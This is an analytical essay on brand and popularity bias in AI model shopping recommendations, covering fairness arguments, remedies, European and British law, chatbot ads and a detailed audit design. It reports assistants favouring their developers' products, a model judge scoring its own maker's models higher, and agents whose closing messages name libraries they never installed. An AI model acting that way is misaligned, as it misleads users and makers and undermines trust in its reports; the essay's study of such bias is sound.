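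On the last view, an assistant should act like a friend giving advice and name whatever is best for the person asking, and makers have no say in what it recommends. The view still forbids a developer to favour its own products or a paying partner's at the user's expense. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) uses such independent advice as a benchmark and lists fifteen other objectives, including commercial and strategic ones, that can lead a platform to depart from it.

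If two cloud services suit the user equally well, an assistant could name its developer's own service every time without making any user worse off. A duty to users alone can't explain why that would be wrong. Most people would probably still object, which suggests that they accept at least the equal-chances standard.

### What knowing the user changes

All of these lotteries choose without knowing what each person needs. If the assistant learns this from context or by asking a question worth asking, it can both improve outcomes for users and spread exposure across more options. The table shows the results of applying several policies to the 100 users.

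| What the assistant does | Exposure of the three options | Users who get their best option |
|---|---|---|
| Always names the first | 100%, 0%, 0% | 40 |
| Treats the first two as tied | 50%, 50%, 0% | 37.5 |
| Lottery by market share (70/20/10) | 70%, 20%, 10% | 37.5 |
| Lottery by merit | 40%, 35%, 25% | 34.5 |
| Learns half the users' needs, names the first to the rest | 70%, 17.5%, 12.5% | 70 |
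| Learns every user's needs | 40%, 35%, 25% | 100 |

With complete knowledge, the makers get exactly the exposure that the merit lottery would give them, without making any user worse off. Even partial knowledge serves users better than any lottery and gives all three makers some recommendations.

This works because the 100 users want different things. If everybody wants the same thing from a battery and one brand is 2% better, the assistant will recommend that brand to every buyer, however much it learns about them. If two batteries are interchangeable, knowing the user gives it no reason to choose one over the other. Knowing the user also doesn't help a company the assistant knows nothing about. The assistant may learn that someone has eczema and still be unable to match them with a suitable cream from a small company, because it has never read what the cream contains.

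### Harmless answers and harmful policies

Suppose a million people a week ask an assistant to recommend a moisturizer, ten brands are equally good, and one person in fifty buys the brand it recommends. If the assistant always recommends the same brand, that brand gets 20,000 sales a week and the other nine get none. If it chooses among the ten at random, each gets about 2,000. Buyers would have no grounds for complaint under either policy, because the brands are equally good.

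According to the argument from scale, the fixed default can still be wrong because a rule applied across a million answers might put a company out of business, even though no single answer would. Buyers can then lose too, because a brand with no surviving rivals can raise its prices. *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) describes both effects for platforms in general: recommendations can weaken competition, and a platform can use its control over them to extract money from buyers and sellers. A developer chooses the rule, or at least chooses to keep it, and can foresee its total effect, so the developer should judge the rule by that effect rather than answer by answer.

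An assistant's default is closer to one decision applied a million times than to the uncoordinated choices of a million shoppers who each prefer Nike. Even if those shoppers wrong nobody when a smaller brand fails as a result, the same may not be true of the assistant's default.

How much this matters now depends on how much buying passes through assistants. *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), an advisory opinion from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the worldwide AI agent sector in May 2026. Few companies therefore set the rules. But agents sent shopping sites in France less than 5% of their traffic, a share the authority expects to reach nearly 25% by 2030. If that is right, the argument is mainly a reason to choose good rules before the defaults influence many purchases.

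One can also object that makers have no claim to a recommendation, just as a restaurant critic may ignore a café without wronging its owner. Singh and Joachims accept that claims vary, from library books, which have little right to exposure, to job applicants, who have a good deal. A moisturizer brand falls between them, since people's incomes depend on it but nobody is judging them personally. Makers still have a modest claim not to lose every sale for an arbitrary reason when treating them better would take nothing from users. That claim supports lotteries between equally good options, but not proportional exposure, which does take something from users.

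Disagreement about merit is also a problem for proportional exposure, as the example of the two shoes shows. It is less of a problem for the rule for ties, because a developer can set the margin wide enough to cover reasonable disagreement and knows the largest loss in merit the rule can cause.

The last objection is that forced variety can mislead, because people take a recommendation as the assistant's judgement. Under the merit lottery, 60% of answers would name something other than the assistant's best guess, and a user who reads "my pick would be" couldn't tell which answers those were. Honest wording removes most of this problem. An assistant can write that three creams look equally good and that it chose one at random. But if it wrote that it had chosen a worse cream to be fair to the manufacturer, people would be unlikely to keep using it.

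### Who pays for each remedy

**Randomizing ties** barely harms users if the tied options really are equally good, and the incumbent loses sales it had no special claim to. The hard part for the developer is finding the ties. Raising the model's temperature doesn't replace that work, because it can bring in bad options along with good ones. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the random draw to the user's identity, so that someone who asks twice gets the same answer. An easier step is to shuffle the products that a search returns before the model reads them, since models favour whatever comes first.

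**Re-ranking** means generating candidates and then reordering them to meet a fairness rule. In Singh and Joachims' examples, this makes the ranking less useful to users, by between a fraction of a percent and about a fifth. It also can't help a brand that the model never proposes. *FAIDER* (2026) applies a correction while a language model generates its recommendations, and it improved both fairness and ranking quality compared with methods that repair the prompt. But its fairness measure concerns the meaning of recommendations, and the paper treats exposure for makers as a different goal, so the result doesn't show that exposure can be made fairer without lowering ranking quality.

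**Changing the preference data** requires the developer to collect new judgements and train the model again. Users and makers bear the risk of side effects. Parikh found that preference optimization changed models' brand choices even though the data contained almost no brands, so a developer who adds examples in favour of small makers can't be sure what else will change. The likely failure is that a new favourite replaces the old one, which helps only one maker.

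**Explaining the choice** takes users a few seconds to read. It lets them notice a bad reason, such as "it's the best-known brand", but only if the explanation is true. The French authority's experiment gives reason to doubt that it will be. In May 2026 the authority put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini with web search. According to the trade publication PPC Land, ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87.4% of the questions about what to buy and cited it in 1.0% of the answers. For Wikipedia, the figures were 32.0% and 3.5%. The authority cautions that the tests aren't statistically significant, but gaps this wide suggest that a list of citations is a poor guide to where a recommendation came from.

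**Searching current sources** uses the developer's computing power and makes the user wait. ChatGPT typically sent four queries per answer in the French test. Search can find a product that is missing from the training text, but it also gives power to whoever owns the sources. For questions about completing a purchase, Gemini consulted the price-comparison site Idealo 87.0% of the time and the retailer Cdiscount 62.5% of the time. ChatGPT often translated French questions into English before searching, which could disadvantage a small French shop whose website is in French.

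Choosing at random between options that are truly tied and running short trials offer the most benefit relative to their drawbacks, because users lose little or end up better off. Re-ranking options by merit is harder to justify while assistants can still learn more about what people need.

### What the law requires

The rules that European and British regulators have applied to assistants so far deal with transparency, companies that favour themselves, and practices that mislead consumers, and none of them gives a less-known maker a right to be recommended.

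Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer a version of these systems that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The European Commission added ChatGPT to this group on 31 August 2026 by designating it a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

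Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation will bring risk assessments, independent audits and data access for outside researchers. They consider it unsettled whether these duties cover ordinary chat, where the model may answer without searching. That question matters for defaults because exposure in training most directly influences answers from memory. OpenAI reports 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, but these are only some of ChatGPT's users there. The risks OpenAI must assess include harm to minors, elections and media pluralism. Neither the Commission nor Vermeulen and Lemoine mention fair treatment of shoe companies among these risks.

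Self-preferencing means that a platform treats its own products better than the competing products it carries. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) forbids "gatekeepers", very large companies designated by the European Commission, from doing this in rankings. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), the Commission found that Google Search ranked Google's own services, including shopping comparison, flights, hotels and maps, more favourably than similar services from others. The Commission ordered Google to stop and, according to Rijo's *Explaining self-preferencing* (2026), fined it €890 million.

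That decision concerns a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the DMA doesn't list generative AI among the services it covers, though OpenAI could become a gatekeeper through ChatGPT's search function if it met the thresholds. So the ban doesn't clearly cover a coding agent that prefers its developer's cloud service, as the agents in Catal and colleagues' test did. It doesn't apply at all to an assistant that always names Nike, because the assistant's developer doesn't own Nike. Franck and Peitz similarly conclude that the DMA as a whole limits how gatekeepers may design recommendations but doesn't regulate the power to recommend itself.

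Competition authorities have done more to monitor AI agents than to impose requirements on them. In an opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence warns that agents could gain power over demand by using unclear or discriminatory criteria for visibility and by showing only a few offers. It calls for particular vigilance about the parameters that affect how agents select, rank or recommend services. The opinion is not binding and does not accuse any company of breaking the law.

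In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (2026) confirmed in November that existing consumer law applies to personal AI agents. Suppliers must describe their agents clearly, without misleading consumers or omitting key information. An agent sold as impartial that secretly favoured a partner would be hard to reconcile with these requirements, but one that honestly defaulted to a famous brand would not.

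The CMA itself also faces the problem of fair exposure. It has proposed letting AI assistants appear on the screens where people choose a default search service in Chrome and on Android phones. These screens have limited room, so someone has to decide which services get a place. EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026) reports that Google opposes the plan, OpenAI wants broad eligibility, and the search company DuckDuckGo objects that the method of allocating places could favour large AI apps.

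### Advertising inside chatbots

Unknown makers can also pay to be seen through advertising, but it favours makers with large budgets, so it can't replace a fair default. Developers have taken different positions on showing ads. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in the United States in January 2026. It extended them to Europe in August (Euronews, *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week*, 2026). The ads appear on the free and low-cost versions (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, 2026). Perplexity dropped its own tests because it feared losing users' trust, and Anthropic announced in February that it intended to keep Claude free of ads.

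Much of the detail is still company policy, which can change quickly. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to OpenAI's advertising rules between March and August. The latest allowed some health and finance ads.

The law is stricter about concealment. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans showing search results without disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking, and an undisclosed paid recommendation in a chatbot's answer would raise the same concern. Users can't be relied on to notice such ads. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, studied undisclosed advertising in chatbot answers, and many participants reported that the AI had influenced their decisions.

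From January 2027, OpenAI must also publish a repository of the ads it shows in the EU. The repository will show a small maker whether a rival advertised in ChatGPT, but not why the assistant recommends that rival in answers that aren't ads.

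## How to test an assistant's default choices

A small shoe company, a regulator or the assistant's developer can learn more by testing the assistant itself. Suppose one of them wants to audit its recommendations of running shoes in the United States. The numbers in this example, such as 40 runners and five repetitions, are workable choices rather than an established standard.

### The list of brands, popularity and merit

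Before collecting any answers, the auditor draws up the competitive set, the list of brands an assistant could reasonably recommend. Retailers' stock lists, sales figures and independent shoe tests might yield 30 brands that an American runner can easily buy. Malthouse and colleagues added brands from trial runs to their market-research lists. This let in the models' favourites even if market research had missed them, but still left out small brands that both had missed. A cleaner method is to fix the list beforehand and record any other brand an assistant names in a separate column.

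The auditor also chooses the measure of popularity in advance. Otherwise, they could try sales, searches and press mentions, then report whichever best fits the recommendations. Sales of running shoes over the past year are a good main measure because they exclude everything else Nike sells. Search interest is a useful second measure. Google Trends rescales every comparison, so Malthouse and colleagues included the same brand in each batch of searches to make the scores comparable. The age of the popularity data also matters. Some of their market-share data came from 2017 and 2019, although they tested models from 2026.

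Measuring merit takes the most work. The auditor describes 40 runners with different needs and asks five experienced shoe fitters to estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely each brand's most suitable shoe is to satisfy each runner. The fitters see specifications, prices and test results without brand names. They finish before anyone queries an assistant, so its answers can't influence them.

A model would be a cheaper but worse judge. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026), six models compared their own car recommendations with alternatives from a community's list, without being told where either came from. Each pair was shown in both orders, and the alternative won both times in only 1.9% to 6.5% of cases. A model that prefers the alternative contradicts its own advice, which is good evidence that the advice was a mistake. But the low rate doesn't show that the advice was good, because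 a model that overrates Toyota when recommending cars will probably overrate it when judging them. The smallest model, Llama-8B, also picked the first car listed in both orders in 94 of 367 comparisons.

### Writing the requests

The audit uses requests at three levels of detail.

| Level | Example | Number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "recommend a running shoe" | 40 wordings |
| Some detail | "trail running shoes under $120" | 40 runners, 2 wordings each |
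| Full description | "I'm 54, new to running, have wide feet, run on muddy paths and can spend $120" | 40 runners, 2 wordings each |

Real conversations are the best source of wordings. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent users' requests with the original spelling, although people interested in technology are overrepresented in the archives they used. The bare requests should include "choose", "recommend" and "which would you pick", with separate results for each, because Parikh found that the verb can change which brand the assistant picks.

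Rewording a request can change which brands an assistant recommends, even when the meaning stays the same. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, measured the overlap between two lists as the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one. When they repeated a request word for word, the average overlap was between 0.50 and 0.61, depending on the model and its settings. When they changed only the wording, for example from "best CRM" to "top CRM" (software for managing customer relationships), the average overlap was 0.288. For lists of five brands, that is a drop from three or four shared brands to about two. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference.

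Some of the gap between repeated runs and rewordings could come from the requests themselves, since the repeated runs used 50 requests and the rewordings started from about 20 others. Some rewordings also changed "recommend a CRM" to "compare top CRMs", which arguably asks for something else. Still, the gap is wide enough that an audit based on a single wording would be hard to defend. Adding a detail such as a country or the size of the business lowered the overlap to 0.135, but that could be a good sign, since different buyers need different software.

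Test prompts also have to resemble real use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared short tests of gender stereotypes with longer writing tasks, such as a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be a physician. Among three sizes of the Llama 2 model, the middle size looked least biased on all three short tests. On the longer tasks, it was least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected from picking a size at random. The results of the longer tasks didn't agree with one another either. The models are old and the study covers gender, not products, but it gives reason to doubt that one-word answers about shoes predict what an assistant recommends in conversation, or that results for shoes apply to laptops.

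The safest test prompt contains only the user's request, because instructions added for the researcher's convenience can also distort the answers. Malthouse and colleagues told models to return only a list of names in a machine-readable format, which left no room for a clarifying question. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, told shopping agents to judge "what would work well for a typical person", which comes close to asking for a popular product.

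### Collecting and reading the answers

The auditor sends each of the 200 requests five times under each of three conditions: the consumer app, the API with web search, and the API without it. Each request starts a new conversation. This produces 3,000 answers per assistant. The app shows what shoppers see. The API is necessary because some apps don't let users turn search off.

Results from an assistant's app can't substitute for results from its API, or vice versa. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same test questions to the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within seconds of each other, using new browser profiles with memory turned off. The APIs were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, and adjusting their settings didn't reliably close the gap. For shopping requests, Uberti-Bona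 Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's app and API shared only 12% of their displayed websites on average, though some of that difference would also appear between two runs of the same app. Lehr and colleagues found a clearer difference, with GPT-4o favouring its own name on the public website but not through the API.

To test an agent, the auditor records its actions. Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop with eight products per page and logged which one the agent put in the cart. They shuffled the products, which proved essential because position affected the agents' choices. All three main models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly helped.

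A software audit should compare the project's files before and after the agent's work. It should check both the dependency list and the imports in the code, because Twist and Zhang found that agents mostly added testing and development tools to the dependency list, while most of their imports were libraries for the finished program. The agent's closing message is a poor substitute for this comparison because it may mention a library that the agent never installed.

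Researchers then usually have a model extract the brands from thousands of answers. Rienecker and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write their questions and to extract recommendations, including GPT-4o's own. A person checked the extraction for 15 questions per topic and found no errors, so extraction probably didn't distort their results much. The check didn't cover whether GPT-4o's questions resemble those of real shoppers. Extraction is still hard to do consistently. When Jack and colleagues had two models extract recommendations from the same answers, the overlap between the results was only about 0.66.

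The model that extracts brand names from the answers should preferably come from a developer whose assistants aren't being tested. Two people should check its work on a few hundred answers without knowing which assistant wrote them, and count errors separately for famous and little-known brands. If the model misses little-known brands, the assistants will appear to favor famous ones even when they don't.

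### How many answers are enough

Suppose a brand appears in a share p of answers. The chance that it is missing from n independent answers is

(1 − p)^n.

If a brand never appears in n answers, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A brand that never appears in 40 answers could still have a true rate as high as 7.5%, or about one user in 13. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 answers without the brand.

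The rule assumes independent answers, and repeated runs of one request are not independent evidence about how the assistant treats shoppers in general. Suppose Brooks appears in 80% of answers to half of all possible wordings and in 20% of answers to the other half, so its true average is 50%. With m wordings and k runs of each, the standard error of the estimate is

√(B/m + W/(m × k)).

B is the variance between wordings (0.09 in this example), and W is the variance between runs of the same wording (0.16). The table shows four ways to allocate 200 answers.

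| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 30 points |
| 10 | 20 | 9.9 points |
| 40 | 5 | 5.5 points |
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 points |

If an assistant makes a particular choice 80% of the time under some wordings of a prompt and 20% under others, running one wording 200 times gives a precise estimate of one of those rates, both far from the average. Testing new wordings is therefore more useful than repeating one, though a few repetitions help measure how much the answers vary by chance.

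The same caution applies to a brand that never appears. If it is missing from 200 answers, five to each of 40 wordings, the upper limit on how often it would appear is 1.5%, assuming all the answers are independent. If the five answers to each wording always agreed, there would be only 40 independent answers, and the limit would be 7.5% again.

The auditor can calculate intervals by resampling whole groups of answers. For the bare requests, the auditor draws 40 wordings at random, allowing repeats, keeps all five answers to each, recalculates the result, and does this thousands of times. Chu and Hou resampled 24 groups, each a combination of model, product type and language. Their 73.3% success rate for invented brands with expert claims had an interval of 58.9% to 86.7%. Treating the roughly 450 trials as independent would have given an interval of about 69% to 77%, which is much too narrow.

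### Experiments that separate the causes

The answers collected so far show which brands an assistant chooses but not why. To isolate the effect of the name, the auditor shows the model pairs of identical shoe descriptions and swaps the brand names, so that each name appears equally often with each description and in each position. Everything else, including price, has to match. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models and found that price became almost decisive for some choices once the ratings were equal. A test that equalizes ratings but leaves a small price gap would therefore mostly measure the response to price.

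The names should include famous brands, little-known real ones and invented ones, so that comparing the three groups shows whether small makers share the disadvantage of invented brands. Chu and Hou used GPT-4o-mini to generate their invented names, and some, such as SkinCrafters Pro, look like throwaway labels from an online marketplace. A real brand may not need to be prominent to win. When Chu and Hou asked in Chinese for the top five sunscreen brands during preliminary checks, no model named EltaMD more than 20% of the time, yet EltaMD won every tie against invented brands in Chinese too.

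A win rate between identical products is a poor measure of how strong a preference is. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured strength by adding a sales claim to one of two matched products and raising that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, the model chose the product with the claim at least 95% of the time for each of six claims, but the price increase needed to cancel out the claim's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

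The same method works with a brand name in place of the claim. Suppose the model picks Nike 70% of the time when it costs 4% more than an identical shoe from a little-known brand, and 40% of the time when it costs 6% more. A straight line between these points crosses 50% at

4 + 2 × (70 − 50)/(70 − 40) = 5.3.

For that model, the Nike name is then worth about 5.3% of the price. This figure depends less on the straight line when the tested prices are closer together.

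This figure also depends on how sensitive the model is to price. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose it 1% of the time and Amazon's Nova Micro chose it 44% of the time. When a product had a strong sales claim, Nova Micro kept choosing it at more than double the price, which reflects the model's insensitivity to price more than the effect of the claim. Product order can also mislead an auditor. A model that always picks the first product will choose Nike exactly half the time if Nike is listed first in half the trials, so the auditor needs to look at each order separately.

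If the test gives one brand a higher rating, the auditor should check that the model responds to a rating difference of that size. Allouah and colleagues gave one of several otherwise identical listings a lead of 0.1 stars. Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it, but GPT-4o failed to choose it in 71.7% of trials. If an unknown brand loses despite such a lead, the model may not have responded to the rating difference, rather than having favoured the rival's name.

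These experiments need many product pairs as well as many trials. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials, but used only six product pairs for headphones and six for coffee machines. Across the headphone pairs, the value of one claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% of the price, and the researchers warn that the number of trials is a poor guide to how well the results apply to new products.

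To test whether frequency in training text explains the default choices, the auditor repeats the name swaps with an OLMo model and counts how often each brand appears in its training corpus, both overall and in sentences that recommend running shoes. A correlation between these counts and the value of each name would support the frequency explanation without proving it. A stronger test would train copies of the model on extra text that neutrally mentions an invented brand 10, 100 or 1,000 times, then have each copy choose between that brand and an otherwise equal option. If copies trained on more mentions chose the brand more often, frequency alone would be a cause.

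Testing whether a model favours its developer's products requires a category in which the developer has a product, such as browsers or cloud services. The auditor compares how often the developer's model and rivals' models pick that product, as Catal and colleagues did. Models used as judges need a similar check. In *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, GPT-5.1 scored OpenAI's models on Chinese conversations only 0.016 points higher than the other judges did, but it scored models unrelated to any judge's developer 0.263 points lower. The difference, 0.279 points, measures its preference for OpenAI's models, which would have been hidden if only their scores had been compared.

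### Harm to users and unfairness to makers

For each detailed request, the user's loss is the fitters' score for the best shoe minus their score for the shoe the assistant put first. The auditor compares the average loss for runners whose best shoe comes from a popular brand with the average for runners whose best shoe comes from a little-known one. An average loss of 4 points in the first group and 15 in the second would show that popularity bias harms users. If both groups averaged 15, that would show the advice is bad for reasons unrelated to popularity.

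Runners best served by small brands may also have needs that are harder to meet. The auditor can check this by repeating the requests with the specifications of every candidate shoe included. If the gap disappears, the assistant lacked the information or failed to use it, but if the gap remains, the assistant favors popular names even when it has the specifications. Both problems hurt users, and they need different remedies.

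For requests that include no details about the runner, the auditor compares the assistant's default with the shoe with the highest average score across the 40 runners, weighted by how common each kind of runner is. The assistant should get credit for asking a clarifying question only to the extent that real users answer it.

Auditors have to set the limits before they see the results. A reasonable limit for harm is five points, for both the gap between popular and little-known brands and the shortfall of the default. The assistant fails if the whole 95% interval is above five points and passes if the whole interval is below; otherwise the result is inconclusive. Without this rule, an assistant could pass because the audit was too small to detect a problem.

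Unfairness to makers is easiest to judge when the fitters' scores are practically tied. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study of coding agents, rejects equal shares as a benchmark because competing libraries are rarely equally suitable. It looks for a favourite that gets more than half of the choices and stays the same across two tools and two programming languages. In the shoe audit, the fitters have identified the ties, so equal shares are a fair starting point. A fixed limit of one half would be too strict for two tied shoes, since equal treatment would give each of them half. Setting the limit midway between an equal share and 100% gives 75% for two shoes and 60% for five.

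| Result | Harm to users? | Unfair to makers? |
|---|---|---|
| Users lose more when a little-known brand makes the best shoe | Yes | Yes |
| One of five tied shoes gets 90% of recommendations | No | Yes |
| The default for bare requests scores well below the best single shoe | Yes | Yes, to the maker of the better shoe |
| A brand never appears, and the fitters never rate its shoes near the top | No | No |
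| Recommendations don't match market shares | Not shown | Not shown |
| A model picks its developer's equally good product more often than rivals' models do | No | Yes |

The last column assumes that equally good options deserve equal chances.

### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the version tested, on the date it was tested. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the products' shares of purchases changed substantially and the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row. Users may not know that the model has changed. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used the ChatGPT website without logging in, it didn't show which model was answering.

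The auditor should therefore save every answer with its date and any model name shown, and repeat the 40 bare requests each month. A shift larger than the sampling error would be a reason to rerun the full audit. Keeping some requests private also prevents developers from training their models on them. The fitters' scores stay valid longer than the verdict, because they depend only on the shoes and need updating only when prices change or makers release new shoes.
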